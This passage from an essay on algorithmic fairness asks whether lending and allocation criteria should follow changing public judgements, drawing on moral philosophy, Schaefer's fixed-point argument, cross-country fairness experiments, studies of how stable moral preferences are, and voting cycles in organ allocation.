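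A realist can accept either account but has to say which principle stayed fixed. According to the European Women's Lobby (2011), campaigners had argued in 2009 that sex, like race, is beyond a person's control. If nobody should pay more because of something they cannot control, pricing by sex was always unfair, but so is pricing by age, which insurers commonly use. If the principle is that insurers should use only good evidence of risk, whether pricing by sex is fair depends on the facts. However, changing facts cannot fully explain why it came to be judged unfair, because the exemption applied only where accurate data still showed a difference.

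The *Test-Achats* reasoning looks most like reflective equilibrium. Europe's legislators had endorsed a general principle and an exception that did not fit it. Removing either would have restored coherence, and the Court removed the exception because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires equality between men and women in all areas. For the years before Europe had made such commitments, a constructivist has to ask what insurers and their customers would have endorsed if they had thought it through, with men and women having an equal say, which is a reasonable question that nobody can answer with certainty.

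A relativist will probably say that the practice became unfair when Europe's standards changed, but it is hard to say when that was. *How long before we have sex free underwriting?*, in the trade magazine Post, notes that people had been challenging such pricing in Britain for over 25 years. The 2004 directive endorsed equal premiums but allowed exceptions, and Belgium made an exception only for life assurance. Throughout this period Europeans disagreed about whether the practice was fair, so a relativist needs a way to decide whose standards counted as Europe's.

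The Court had to decide only whether the exemption was legally valid. The date in its ruling gave insurers time to adapt and does not imply that charging men and women different premiums was fair on 20 December 2012 and unfair the next day.

### When opinion turns against a minority

A system that follows people's values is easier to favour when those values are improving than when they are getting worse. Suppose a country surveys its residents every year and makes lenders apply whatever approval ratio the median respondent supports. For some years, that is a minimum of 0.8. Then a campaign spreads false stories that people in group B, a minority, borrow without intending to repay. The median respondent now wants lenders to approve people in B at no more than half the rate for A. The system works as its designers intended, so a lender that approves 60 people in A can approve only 30 in B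 and turns away ten who would have repaid.

A realist can say that the new opinion is false and that lenders should ignore it. But a realist who relied on the survey when it supported 0.8 needs a reason to distrust it now, other than disliking the result. One good reason is that opinions are evidence about fairness only if people form them in a way that tends to produce true opinions. People who have believed a false story and never heard from anyone in B are unreliable judges of what is fair. So if surveys are to count as evidence, even a realist needs a way to separate considered judgement from mere opinion.

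A simple relativist has to say that the new rule is fair by the standards of this society. That does not oblige anyone to obey the rule, and a relativist elsewhere can still condemn it by other standards. People within the society may also have grounds to criticize it. Most of them may still believe that a lender should judge applicants on their own records, which conflicts with the new rule. Members of B also belong to the society, and treating the majority's opinion as its standard leaves them out. These two replies are reasonable, but both imply that the society's standards can differ from the opinions the survey records. If the hostility were deep, consistent and shared by nearly everyone, a relativist would have little to appeal to within that society.

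Constructivism already includes the filter, because it depends on what people would endorse after suitable reflection. Constructivists could ask whether respondents would still support the cap if they learned that everyone in B whom the lender approves repays, whether people in B had a say, and whether respondents would accept a similar cap on any other group with the same repayment record. They could also use Rawls's own test, the veil of ignorance, under which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. The cap would probably fail all of these tests.

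A prejudice could still survive some of these tests. Somebody might know all the facts, apply the cap consistently and be willing to live under it if they turned out to belong to B. The constructivist then has to accept the result or require that suitable reflection treat everyone as an equal. That requirement is attractive, but it assumes the main point at issue, and a realist will ask what justifies it other than its being true. Christine Korsgaard offers one answer. On her view, as Dasgupta (2025) describes it in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, moral judgements are true because of what it is to be a free agent who acts for reasons. If she is right, the requirement does not depend on anyone's opinion, but many philosophers doubt that so much follows from the nature of agency.

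A strict filter can also block good changes. Van der Burg warns that demands for coherence, consensus and impartiality tend to screen out whatever might lead people to change their moral views, because new views usually start as poorly articulated doubts held by a minority. In the Dutch churches of the 1960s, a few pioneers cautiously asked for more sympathy towards homosexuals, not knowing this would lead to same-sex marriage. A test based on consensus would have counted against them. He also rejects Rawls's proposal to keep religious and other comprehensive doctrines out of official political argument. He thinks excluding opponents of same-sex marriage would alienate them, whereas open debate might change their minds, since people often find their reasons harder to state than they expected.

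These arguments concern what people may say in a debate, and the standard for changing a system's decisions can be stricter. The country can let people argue for the cap but refuse to apply it to anyone's loan until its supporters have corrected the false claims and heard from the people it would affect. It should apply the same test to changes it favors, because otherwise the test only enforces the opinions of whoever runs it.

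Van der Burg doubts that anyone can tell during a moral change whether it is progress, decline or neutral adaptation, because there is no neutral standpoint for judging it. That seems too pessimistic here, because the campaign depends on a false claim about repayment that anyone with the lender's records can check today.

### A society that never settles

Even well-informed judgements may keep changing. The philosopher Alexander Schaefer, in *Is Justice a Fixed Point?*, argues that political theorists have underestimated this problem. His argument has six steps:

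1. People's values help determine which conception of justice is correct, and their values change.
2. So the correct conception may be a moving target.
3. Theorists usually respond by arguing that their favoured conception would be stable. Rawls spends a third of *A Theory of Justice* on this. But a society can be in a stable equilibrium only if it has an equilibrium at all.
4. A theorem by the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani lists conditions that together guarantee an equilibrium, and real societies could plausibly violate each of them.
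5. So anyone who describes a stable just society should first give some reason to think that an equilibrium exists.
6. Theorists would do better to study how societies change, and to ask whether good features of that process are robust.

We can describe the state of a society by a list of numbers, x, such as the share of people who support each rule. A function f gives the state a year later. A fixed point is a state x* for which f(x*) = x*, so a society that reaches it stays there. This is what Schaefer means by an equilibrium. An equilibrium is stable if the society returns to it after a disturbance. A pencil balanced on its tip is in equilibrium, but the slightest push topples it, while a marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back when pushed.

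Kakutani's theorem also covers cases where a state has several possible successors. A fixed point is then a state that has itself among them. The theorem guarantees at least one if four conditions hold:

- The set of possible states is compact, which means that its numbers cannot grow without limit and that it includes its own boundary.
- The set is convex, so any blend of two possible states is also possible.
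- The function has a closed graph. Roughly, states that are almost the same do not lead to completely different results.
- Every state has at least one possible successor, and any blend of two possible successors is possible too.

Ingham and Wiens (2022), in *The Stability of the Just Society*, describe some of Schaefer's counterexamples. A society might approach full equality without being able to reach it, so the set of possible states lacks part of its boundary. If such a society halves its remaining inequality every year, it never stops changing and has no fixed point. Or the public's conception of justice might bend gradually, like a stick, and then snap, which makes the function jump.

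Applying a rule can also wear away the support for it. In a made-up example, the law requires the lender to meet the 0.8 approval ratio whenever at least half the public supports it. Let s be the percentage in favour. While the rule is in force, people hear about the eight extra loans in B that nobody repays, and support falls by 20 points in a year. When the rule is not in force, people hear that B has a much lower approval rate, and support rises by 20 points. So

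f(s) = s − 20 if s ≥ 50

f(s) = s + 20 if s < 50

If support starts at 60%, it alternates between 60% and 40% forever, and the lender approves 48 people in B one year and 40 the next. There is no fixed point, because support always moves by 20 points. The example meets every condition except the closed graph, which fails because support of 50% leads to 30%, but support of 49.9% leads to 69.9%.

The jump occurs because the law is either fully in force or not in force. Suppose the regulator instead tightens the rule gradually as support for it grows, so that the yearly change in support falls linearly from +20 points when nobody is in favour to −20 when everybody is. Then f(s) = 0.6s + 20, which has a fixed point at 50%. If support starts at 60%, it falls to 56%, then 53.6%, and approaches 50%. Whether support cycles can therefore depend on how a society's institutions turn opinion into rules.

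A society may never reach a fixed point, even if one exists. For example, if f(s) = 100 − s, all four conditions hold and 50% is a fixed point, but a society that starts at 60% alternates between 60% and 40%.

Schaefer wants theorists to replace stability with robustness, which *Is Justice a Fixed Point?* (2023) defines as a system's ability "to maintain general desiderata in the face of an evolving conception of justice". The cycling society has some robustness. If the lender predicts repayment perfectly, then in every year of the cycle it approves all applicants who would repay, with or without the ratio. Equal opportunity therefore holds throughout, even as the public repeatedly changes its mind about the ratio.

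### Replies to Schaefer

Ingham and Wiens think that Schaefer puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. Kakutani's conditions are sufficient for a fixed point but not necessary, so a society that violates them may still have one. Suppose that in the cycling society, support of 90% or more sustains itself because people have grown used to the rule. The function still jumps at 50%, but 90% is now a fixed point, which anyone can confirm by checking that f(90) = 90. A theorist who claims that a particular society would last has to show this only for that society and does not need a general theorem.

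Ingham and Wiens give an example from the study of elections, in which two candidates each pick a position on a line and want only to win. The result can change abruptly when one moves slightly past the other, so the game violates the closed-graph condition. But if voters like a position less the further it is from their favourite, the game still has exactly one equilibrium, in which both candidates choose the median voter's favourite position.

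This reply succeeds against the fifth step of Schaefer's argument. Rawls still has to defend his claim that a just society would stay just, but he had to do that anyway. The reply does not show that real societies settle, and Ingham and Wiens do not claim that it does.

They also use the argument against Schaefer's alternative. The numbers in x can describe processes as well as states, for instance how well a society protects rights or prevents violence. A robust process would then be a fixed point among processes, and a similar story gives reason to doubt that one exists. For example, inequality might grow slowly until a revolution ends the process that produced it.

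This objection is weaker, because it sets a stricter standard for robustness than Schaefer does. As Ingham and Wiens quote him, a robust process maintains only "some of its qualitative features", even if everything else about it changes. In the cycling society, support that starts at 60% never settles at a fixed point, but it stays between 40% and 60%. The objection still has some force, since people can turn against the features that Schaefer wants to preserve, and somebody has to explain why they would not.

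Weithman (2023), in *Stability and equilibrium in political liberalism*, also defends Rawls by treating stability as staying within a range. Rawls at first expected a just society to keep to his two principles. He later conceded that its citizens would probably agree only on a family of liberal conceptions, all of which guarantee basic rights and liberties, give them special priority and ensure that everyone has the means to use them. Weithman represents a society as a point in three dimensions, which stand for its basic liberties, equality of opportunity and guaranteed minimum. After Rawls's concession, a just society counts as stable if it stays within a small ball around his principles. It can keep moving inside the ball and does not need to settle at a fixed point.

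Something has to keep citizens voting for liberal conceptions of justice. Rawls relied on a Nash equilibrium, in which each person's choice is the best reply to everyone else's. That is a lot to expect when many citizens may compromise or change their minds. Weithman uses a looser idea from the economists Kaushik Basu and Jörgen Weibull, a set of choices "closed under rational behavior". Votes for liberal conceptions form such a set if citizens who expect everyone else to vote for some liberal conception have no reason to vote for one that isn't liberal. They do not have to predict which liberal conception the others will choose.

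Weithman admits that this idea only labels what a Rawlsian still has to show, namely that citizens would want to vote this way. He thinks they would if they wanted to live with others on reciprocal terms, but he does not assume that they will. In the country that turned against group B, many people have lost that desire. If enough of them vote accordingly, the society will leave the ball, and the mathematics does not rule this out.

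This exchange weakens the idea of a single, permanent conception of justice, though the theorem has little to do with that. Rawls had already given up the idea, and Weithman and Schaefer now agree that a society can remain acceptable while its view of justice changes. They still disagree about whether theorists should describe a range of just societies or a process with good features. A realist need not take a side, because the argument assumes that people's values help determine what is just. If they do not, cycles in opinion make the truth about justice harder to find but do not change it.

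A range may be more practical for a lender than a single number. A law could let the minimum approval ratio move between 0.7 and 0.9 with public opinion while always forbidding a cap on any group. These limits restrict the outcome of a change in values, so they protect people in group B even when a campaign passes every test of information and debate. But whoever sets the limits has to defend them as fair, and the limits may later block a change that everybody has good reason to want.

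### An ethics that expects change

Van der Burg would be wary of any limits that nobody expected to revise. He distinguishes two models of morality. The product model treats morality as a set of rules, principles and judgements, and the practice model treats it as a continuing activity in which people act, argue and revise those rules. He thinks both are necessary but that philosophers have concentrated on the product. The four principles of biomedical ethics proposed by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress became so familiar that people now call them the "Georgetown mantra". The longer such principles seem to work, the harder they are to change. They also may not settle new cases, since people have used the principle of autonomy to argue both for and against euthanasia.

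Van der Burg wants moral reflection to reach provisional conclusions, because people must act before the argument is over, but also to stay open to revision. These aims are in tension, since the first favors stable, uncontroversial rules while the second favors dissent and unusual cases. In his view, change comes mainly from the interplay between broad ideals, such as autonomy or privacy, and people's reactions to particular cases. The revised rule on caring for a parent could have come about in this way. The ideal is that lenders should judge people on how they handle money, and the case is a careful saver whom a lender refused because of two years spent caring for a parent. People would then revise the rule about gaps in earnings, which is more specific than the ideal but more general than the case.

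A fairness constraint in software is about as pure an example of morality as a product as there can be. Van der Burg's account suggests treating it as a provisional conclusion and keeping a permanent way for unusual cases to count against it. He also says that law should protect stability and certainty more than academic ethics does. Much the same seems true of lending, since applicants need to know which rule applies to them.

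He is less convincing on moral progress. He writes that Western societies have certainly made such progress in their views on how to treat women, homosexuals and people of colour. But he also says that neither consensus nor apparently good consequences show that people have come closer to a moral truth, since there is no such truth behind the changes. He could reply that the new views come from better reflection with more people taking part, which would be a constructivist standard of progress. He would then have to admit that people can sometimes apply that standard while a change is still happening.

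### Whether the facts choose the concepts

All three answers assume it is clear what people mean by "fair". Dasgupta questions this with an example from football. A striker is offside if she is closer to the goal than the second-last opponent when a teammate passes the ball. Whether she is offside depends only on where the players are standing, so the referee's judgement can be objectively true. But under the rules of 1866 the test was the third-last opponent, so a striker between the third-last and second-last opponents would have been offside then and is onside today. People changed the rule because they preferred the resulting game, not because they discovered that the old rule was false.

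Dasgupta concludes that people can evaluate a judgement by asking whether it is true or whether it uses the right concepts. A judgement would be fully objective only if its truth and the rightness of its concepts were both independent of the people who make it. He argues that the second kind of independence requires an irreducible fact about which concepts are right. He does not believe in such facts, so he does not believe in full objectivity either, though he accepts that others may prefer to keep both.

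The same problem may arise for fairness. Suppose one community uses "fair" for lenders that approve applicants from different groups at equal rates, and another uses it for lenders whose approved borrowers repay at equal rates across groups. If a lender approves exactly the 60 people in group A and 40 in group B who would repay, the first community calls it unfair and the second calls it fair. Both may be right in their own terms, and no further fact about the 200 applicants would settle which term to use. Golub's *Quasi-naturalism and the Problem of Alternative Normative Concepts* describes the general form of this puzzle, which comes from the philosopher Matti Eklund. A community might have concepts that guide its members' actions just as moral concepts guide ours, but that refer to something else. If realists say that people ought to use our concepts, the other community can say the same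 about its own, using its own version of "ought".

Those whom Eklund calls ardent realists hold that reality itself favours certain moral concepts. Lau (2022) doubts that there is any neutral starting point from which to persuade everyone to adopt our moral concepts. Clarke-Doane goes further and argues that even if Williamson is right that people know many moral truths, knowing what they ought to do does not settle what to do. If so, a realist regulator who knew every fact about fairness would still have to decide what to do.

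A person who needs a loan, however, cannot choose which concept of fairness the lender uses, whereas someone who dislikes football's offside rule can play something else. A community that picks its concept of fairness for convenience therefore owes the loan applicant a reason that it does not owe a football player. She can ask what the concept is for and whether it protects people in her position. People can discuss those questions without first agreeing on whether moral facts exist. A change of concept that nobody could defend to her would be hard to call fair on any of the three views.

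## How judgements of fairness shift over time and differ between populations

A regulator who wants a fairness criterion to follow public judgement has to find out what people consider fair and whether that has changed. Whether such a change alters what is fair is a separate question. Judgements of fairness have changed greatly over decades and differ widely between countries. But many people also answer the same question differently from one week to the next, and a system that treats every new answer as a change in values would keep revising its criterion for no reason.

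### Change over decades

In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who approved of marriage between black and white people rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021. Support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996, when Gallup first asked about it, to 71% in 2023.

Figures like these can rise because people change their minds, or because older people die and younger adults with different views take their place, which researchers call cohort replacement. To separate the two, researchers group respondents by year of birth and follow each group from one survey to the next.

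Suppose that in 2000, people born before 1945 make up 40% of adults, and 20% of them support a rule, compared with 50% of younger adults. Overall support is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 38%. By 2020, the older cohort makes up 10% of adults and the younger one 50%. The other 40% are new adults, and 70% of them support the rule. If nobody in the two original cohorts had changed their mind, support would now be 0.1 × 20 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.4 × 70 = 55%. If the 2020 survey finds 61%, cohort replacement accounts for 17 points of the rise and changed minds for the other 6.

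This method gives only the net change in each cohort, so it misses people who moved in opposite directions. It also can't separate the effects of growing older from those of living through a particular period without an outside assumption, because age is the survey year minus the birth year. The sociologist Dawn Baunach used this kind of decomposition in 2012 and found that most of the rise in American support for same-sex marriage between 1988 and 2010 came from people changing their minds.

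That rise has since stalled. Gallup's figure for 2025 was 68%, a drop of three points, which is within the sampling error of such polls. But support among Republicans fell from 55% in 2022 to 41% in 2025, which is too large a drop to be explained by sampling error. Some Republicans may have turned against same-sex marriage, or some supporters of it may have stopped calling themselves Republicans, which would lower the party's figure without anyone changing their mind.

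Opinion on economic fairness has not moved steadily in one direction. According to *Demand for redistribution in the age of inequality*, support for redistribution in Great Britain has fallen despite rising inequality. The book argues that people support redistribution partly out of material self-interest and partly because they think it is fair, so the fall alone does not show that British ideas of fairness have changed.

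### When the answer depends on the situation

People can also change whom they favour while their underlying view stays the same. After a storm cut off Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans, the staff could not evacuate every patient. Over several days, they went from putting the most vulnerable first to trying to save as many people as possible. Chen, Williams and colleagues (2023) cite this case in *Local Justice and Machine Learning* and offer a mathematical model of such shifts, which they tried in a small experiment.

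Their model concerns a planner who hands out a scarce cure in phases, favouring one group in each phase. The state of the epidemic records what share of each group has received the cure, remains susceptible or has died. A person's moral view is a function that scores each state:

R = w₁ × min(x₁, c₁) + w₂ × min(x₂, c₂) + … + wₙ × min(xₙ, cₙ)

Here xᵢ is the share of group i that has received the cure, wᵢ is the weight the person gives to that group, and cᵢ is the share they think is enough for that group. For example, a person might give caregivers a weight of 3 up to a share of 40%, and the elderly a weight of 2 up to 80%. At first, curing an extra percentage point of caregivers adds more to the score than curing an extra percentage point of the elderly. Once 40% of caregivers have received the cure, further doses for them add nothing, so the elderly take priority.

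The planner learns the weights and limits by asking people to choose between two allocation plans, each shown with its projected effects over the next few phases. The score of a plan, R(plan), adds up the gains from each phase, with a discount for time. The model does not expect people to choose perfectly:

Pr(choose plan 1) = exp(R(plan 1)) / [exp(R(plan 1)) + exp(R(plan 2))]

If two plans score equally, each has a 50% chance of being chosen, and a plan that scores one unit higher than the other has a 73% chance. After each answer, the software updates its estimates and picks another question that should be informative.

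Chen and colleagues asked each of 33 online workers 20 such questions, using a simulated population of 10,000 adults. On average, the workers put caregivers first when few people had received the cure. As more people received it, the elderly and those who had complied with public-health advice gained priority, and military personnel dropped to last place. The workers also had to justify each choice in writing, and their reasons generally matched the preferences the software had inferred.

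Chen and colleagues say that the sample was too small to establish statistical significance. Part of the result also follows from the formula. With positive weights, further doses for a group can only lose value as more of its members receive the cure, so the model could not have detected people who care more about a group once its treatment is under way.

In this model, a person's weights and limits stay fixed. A person who switches from prioritising caregivers to prioritising the elderly is applying the same rule to two situations, so their values have not changed. A hospital system could follow this switch by storing the whole rule, whereas a system that stored only "caregivers first" would seem to need a new criterion halfway through the epidemic.

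Experience can quickly change how people make moral decisions. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,328 people in total. Participants faced 13 dilemmas in which a moral rule recommended one option and weighing costs and benefits recommended the other, and they saw the outcome of each choice before the next dilemma. Choosing by costs and benefits always turned out well for some participants, while following the rule always turned out well for the others. In the first experiment, the share choosing by costs and benefits rose from 52% on the first dilemma to 68% on the last in the first group, and fell from 56% to 44% in the second.

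The effect carried over to real donations and to people's moral convictions outside the experiment. Real outcomes are seldom so one-sided, but the result suggests that a survey taken just after a well-publicised success or failure may produce different results from one taken a month earlier.

### Dividing the same money in 60 countries

Opinion surveys are a poor way to compare views of fairness across countries, because a Norwegian who calls inequality fair probably has Norwegian inequality in mind. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden avoided this problem by asking Americans and Norwegians to judge identical cases. Two online workers did a job, and one received $6 and the other nothing. An American or Norwegian participant with no stake in the outcome could then leave the money as it was or move some of it to the other worker.

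The experiment had three versions. In one, a lottery decided who got the $6, and in another, the more productive worker earned it. The third also used a lottery, but the poorer worker received only $1 of every $2 taken from the richer one. The researchers used the Gini coefficient to measure the inequality each person left in place. For two people with incomes x and y, the coefficient is |x − y| / (x + y). It is 1 if one worker keeps everything, 0.5 for a split of $4.50 and $1.50, and 0 for equal shares.

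Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians in all three versions. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the accepted Gini was about 0.20 higher in the United States and 0.15 higher in Norway when inequality reflected productivity rather than luck. Whether the transfer was wasteful made almost no difference in either country.

In 2018 the team, now with Erik Sørensen, ran a similar experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries that together hold about 80% of the world's population. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in September 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*. In the draft results in *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2020), rewarding productivity raised the accepted Gini coefficient by 0.26 on average, and making transfers wasteful raised it by 0.05.

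Countries differed most over inequality caused by luck. Norwegians accepted the least inequality from the lottery, and the Chinese accepted the most. Americans were near the middle, with 27 countries accepting less. But when the richer worker had been more productive, only three countries accepted more inequality than the United States.

The researchers explain these patterns with three views of fairness. Suppose one worker makes 30 items and another makes 20, and by luck the first sells each item for $2 while the second sells each for $0.50. They earn $60 and $10, or $70 in total.

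| View | Fair share for each worker | Fair split of the $70 |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Half of the total | $35 / $35 |
| Meritocratic | In proportion to what each produced | $42 / $28 |
| Libertarian | What each earned, luck included | $60 / $10 |

Each person in the 60-country experiment made only one decision, so the researchers could estimate how common each view was in a country but couldn't tell which view a particular person held. If 80% of a country's participants accept inequality based on productivity and 30% accept it when it comes from a lottery, the researchers would estimate 20% egalitarians, 30% libertarians and 50% meritocrats. This assumes that everyone who accepts inequality from luck would also accept it from productivity, which seems plausible but may not hold everywhere.

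The United States and Norway had similar shares of meritocrats. The main difference was that more Americans were libertarians and more Norwegians were egalitarians. Meritocrats were rare in China and India, where, according to Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, the libertarian view was the most common. Across countries, the share of meritocrats rises with national income per person (a correlation of 0.62). Almås and colleagues do not know whether institutions that reward performance lead people to adopt the meritocratic view or whether people who hold it build such institutions.

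Beliefs about the facts also matter. A meritocrat who wrongly thinks that the gap between $60 and $10 comes entirely from harder work will leave the money alone, just as a libertarian would. *Fairness Across the World*, the later version by Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), finds that both fairness views and beliefs about the causes of inequality help explain people's attitudes to redistribution. Support for redistribution in a country could therefore fall because people have come to believe that the rich work harder, even if their views of what is fair have not changed.

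People may interpret even identical cases differently. Tungodden told Science Norway that some cultures do not recognise luck at all and see a purpose behind every event. A participant who believes this may see the lottery winner as someone who was meant to win.

Views of fairness also depend on age and upbringing. Among Norwegian schoolchildren, most fifth-graders were egalitarians, but from seventh grade on the majority were meritocrats. *Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025) describes another experiment, in which more than 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway decided whether to equalise the rewards of two children who had done the same task. Norwegians were far more inclined to do so. A regulator could not assume that a criterion from one of these countries matched opinion in the other, even for a case as simple as dividing six dollars between two people.

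### Millions of answers about self-driving cars

The Moral Machine study (2018) covered far more countries but had less control over who took part. Edmond Awad and colleagues built a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, and collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors generally preferred to save more lives over fewer, people over pets, and the young over the old. The countries fell into three broad clusters, and the preference for the young was weaker in the one that included many Asian countries.

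These results describe the website's visitors, who were disproportionately young men. The website also made them choose between two groups, so they could not say that the car should ignore age. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray gave people that option in a 2020 study, most preferred to treat the potential victims equally. A forced choice can therefore suggest a preference for saving the young among people who would rather ignore age.

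Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used Moral Machine data from 1.3 million people to build a system that predicts how people would vote on a new dilemma and combines the predicted votes. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Societal Resources* (2021) raises the concern that such systems could perpetuate injustices, since machine learning has often reproduced unwanted human biases. Larger samples would not remove this risk, because they would still include prejudices that most people share.

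### Asking about the criteria themselves

In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Megha Srivastava, Hoda Heidari and Andreas Krause (2019) tested which mathematical criterion best matched each person's judgements of fairness. They showed online workers the predictions that two hypothetical algorithms made for the same people and asked which algorithm was more discriminatory. They chose each new pair based on earlier answers. Demographic parity matched best both for predicting the risk of reoffending and for predicting the risk of skin cancer, even after the researchers explained the alternatives. When errors could affect how long patients lived, however, participants gave more weight to accuracy relative to equality.

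Studies of other decisions have found different preferences. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) reviews earlier work in which people preferred loan decisions that took account of each applicant's payback rate, and bail algorithms that equalised false positive rates between groups. People who care about payback rates may accept different approval rates between groups, which demographic parity forbids.

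People may want different fairness criteria for loans, bail and medicine, but the studies can't establish this because they also asked different questions. Choosing the more discriminatory of two algorithms is a different task from dividing money between two borrowers, and a person might favour parity in the first and repayment rates in the second even if both concerned loans. To isolate the effect of the stakes, researchers would have to keep the task the same and vary only the consequences of an error.

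People's group membership seems to affect their judgements of fairness most when an algorithm deliberately favours one group. In the 2025 study, which asked about hiring and criminal justice, people of all political leanings approved of algorithms that treated groups equally and condemned those that favoured privileged groups. They split over algorithms that favoured marginalised groups. Liberals and members of racial minorities rated these about as highly as the equal ones, while conservatives and white participants rated them about as badly as those that favoured privileged groups. Here too the disagreement was partly factual, because participants differed over which groups, if any, are marginalised.

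It is harder to say how much these judgements vary by country, because most such studies recruit Americans. The experiments on dividing money give reason to expect large differences, but how people in a country divide lottery winnings doesn't show which lending criterion they would prefer.

### The same person on another day

All these comparisons assume that a person's answer today is a good guide to their answer next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by repeatedly asking people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the order of the patients or their features shuffled to make the questions harder to recognise.

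When one patient in a pair had an obviously stronger claim, people gave the same answer at least 99% of the time. On contested pairs, they departed from their usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time, according to the paper's summary. In the larger of its two studies, which analysed 52 people, the average for the three contested pairs was 12% to 14%, and only five people were consistent on all six questions. Someone who departs from their usual answer 14% of the time will answer the same question differently on two occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

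Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason people answered inconsistently. They took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice, and they were less consistent when their other answers implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. Some may have been indifferent, but Boerstler and colleagues point out that the choice would still matter to the patients, and that a system learns most from these close calls about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

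They also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of all pairs of patients, compared with 73% for models of different people. The researchers then trained models on answers generated by a fixed rule. These agreed only 89% of the time, because 60 answers are too few to determine even a perfectly consistent rule. A system that compared two such models would therefore find 11% disagreement even for someone whose values had not changed.

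Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions within two weeks. On average, participants departed from their usual answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. Predictions from models trained on sessions further apart also matched slightly less often, which hints at some drift in addition to this inconsistency. Models trained on a person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable by both measures than for stable people, and their predictions for the unstable group tended to get worse over time.

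### Telling a change in values from noise

Suppose a regulator surveys 1,000 people every year and tells lenders to follow the majority. If 52% of the public support a rule, the survey will show a majority against it about one year in ten, just by chance. Lenders would change their decisions, then change them back a year later. The regulator could prevent most of this by requiring a larger majority, or the same result in two successive surveys, before changing the rule.

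A changed sample can produce a larger and more lasting error. If 70% of younger adults and 40% of older ones support the rule, a telephone survey that reaches equal numbers of each finds 55% support. If the regulator then moves the survey online and 80% of respondents are young, support appears to rise to 64%. Cohort replacement shifts the average in the same way, but in that case the population itself has changed. The regulator can tell the two apart by weighting each survey to match the population's actual age structure.

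Changes in question wording can also be mistaken for changes in opinion, especially in long survey series, because language dates. In 1958, Gallup asked about marriages between "white and colored people", a phrase no pollster would use today. Wording could not explain a rise in approval from 4% to 94%, but it could easily explain a change of five points. When a question has to change, the standard precaution is to give the old version to a random half of respondents and the new version to the rest. Any difference beyond sampling error is then an effect of the wording.

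To separate noise from lasting change, the regulator has to ask the same people the same question at least three times, with one short gap and one long one. In a panel of 1,000 people, for example, 520 might support the rule at first.

| Compared with the first answers | After one week | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Switched from support to opposition | 100 | 180 |
| Switched from opposition to support | 100 | 90 |
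| Total support | 520 | 430 |

Few people are likely to have changed their values within the week, so its 200 switches give an estimate of the noise. After two years there are 270 switches, twice as many towards opposition as towards support. If each switch were equally likely to go either way, a result this lopsided would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. The regulator should look at the total number of switches as well as their direction. If 200 people had moved each way after two years, support would still be 520, but there would be twice as many switches as after a week, perhaps because two groups were moving apart.

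People drop out of panels, which changes the sample. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, 1,410 people took part, but only 132 completed all five sessions and passed the attention checks. Repeated questioning may also change the answers of those who stay. Surveying a new random sample alongside each round would help, because a shift that appears in the panel but not in the new sample probably comes from dropout or repeated questioning.

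The questions should also describe the facts of each case in full, as the kidney and money experiments did. Otherwise people's answers may change because they have new beliefs about who repays loans or how many patients are waiting. Asking about those beliefs separately would let the regulator see whether people's factual beliefs or their values had changed.

Even a real and lasting shift in answers can be hard to interpret. Many of the more consistent participants in Keswani and colleagues' study relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have grown tired and taken shortcuts. A system should adapt only to the first kind of change, but the participants' choices would look the same in either case. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers will have to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices.

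## Turning conflicting judgements into one rule: the allocation of donor organs

Even if a regulator could measure everybody's judgements of fairness without error, people would still disagree, and a system can apply only one rule to each case, so somebody has to combine the judgements. The United States has tried to do this openly for the allocation of donor organs, with public consultations, published weights and recorded votes, and its experience shows how hard it is.

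### A vote with no winner

Suppose three groups of equal size must decide whether urgency, waiting time or distance from the donor should matter most in allocating kidneys.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Urgency | Waiting time | Nearness |
| Patients | Waiting time | Nearness | Urgency |
| Transport coordinators | Nearness | Urgency | Waiting time |

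Doctors and coordinators prefer urgency to waiting time. Doctors and patients prefer waiting time to nearness. But patients and coordinators prefer nearness to urgency, so every criterion loses to another by two groups to one. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each group's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles of this kind in 1785.

A chairperson can force a result by holding the votes in rounds, but then the order of the rounds decides the winner. If the first vote is between urgency and waiting time, urgency wins and then loses to nearness. Whichever criterion enters last wins. Giving two points for a first choice and one for a second doesn't help either, because each criterion gets three points.

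The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem is general. Unless one person dictates the result, no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can meet four conditions at once: accept any set of individual rankings, always produce a consistent overall ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and compare two options only by how people rank those two.

### Averages, regions and discussion

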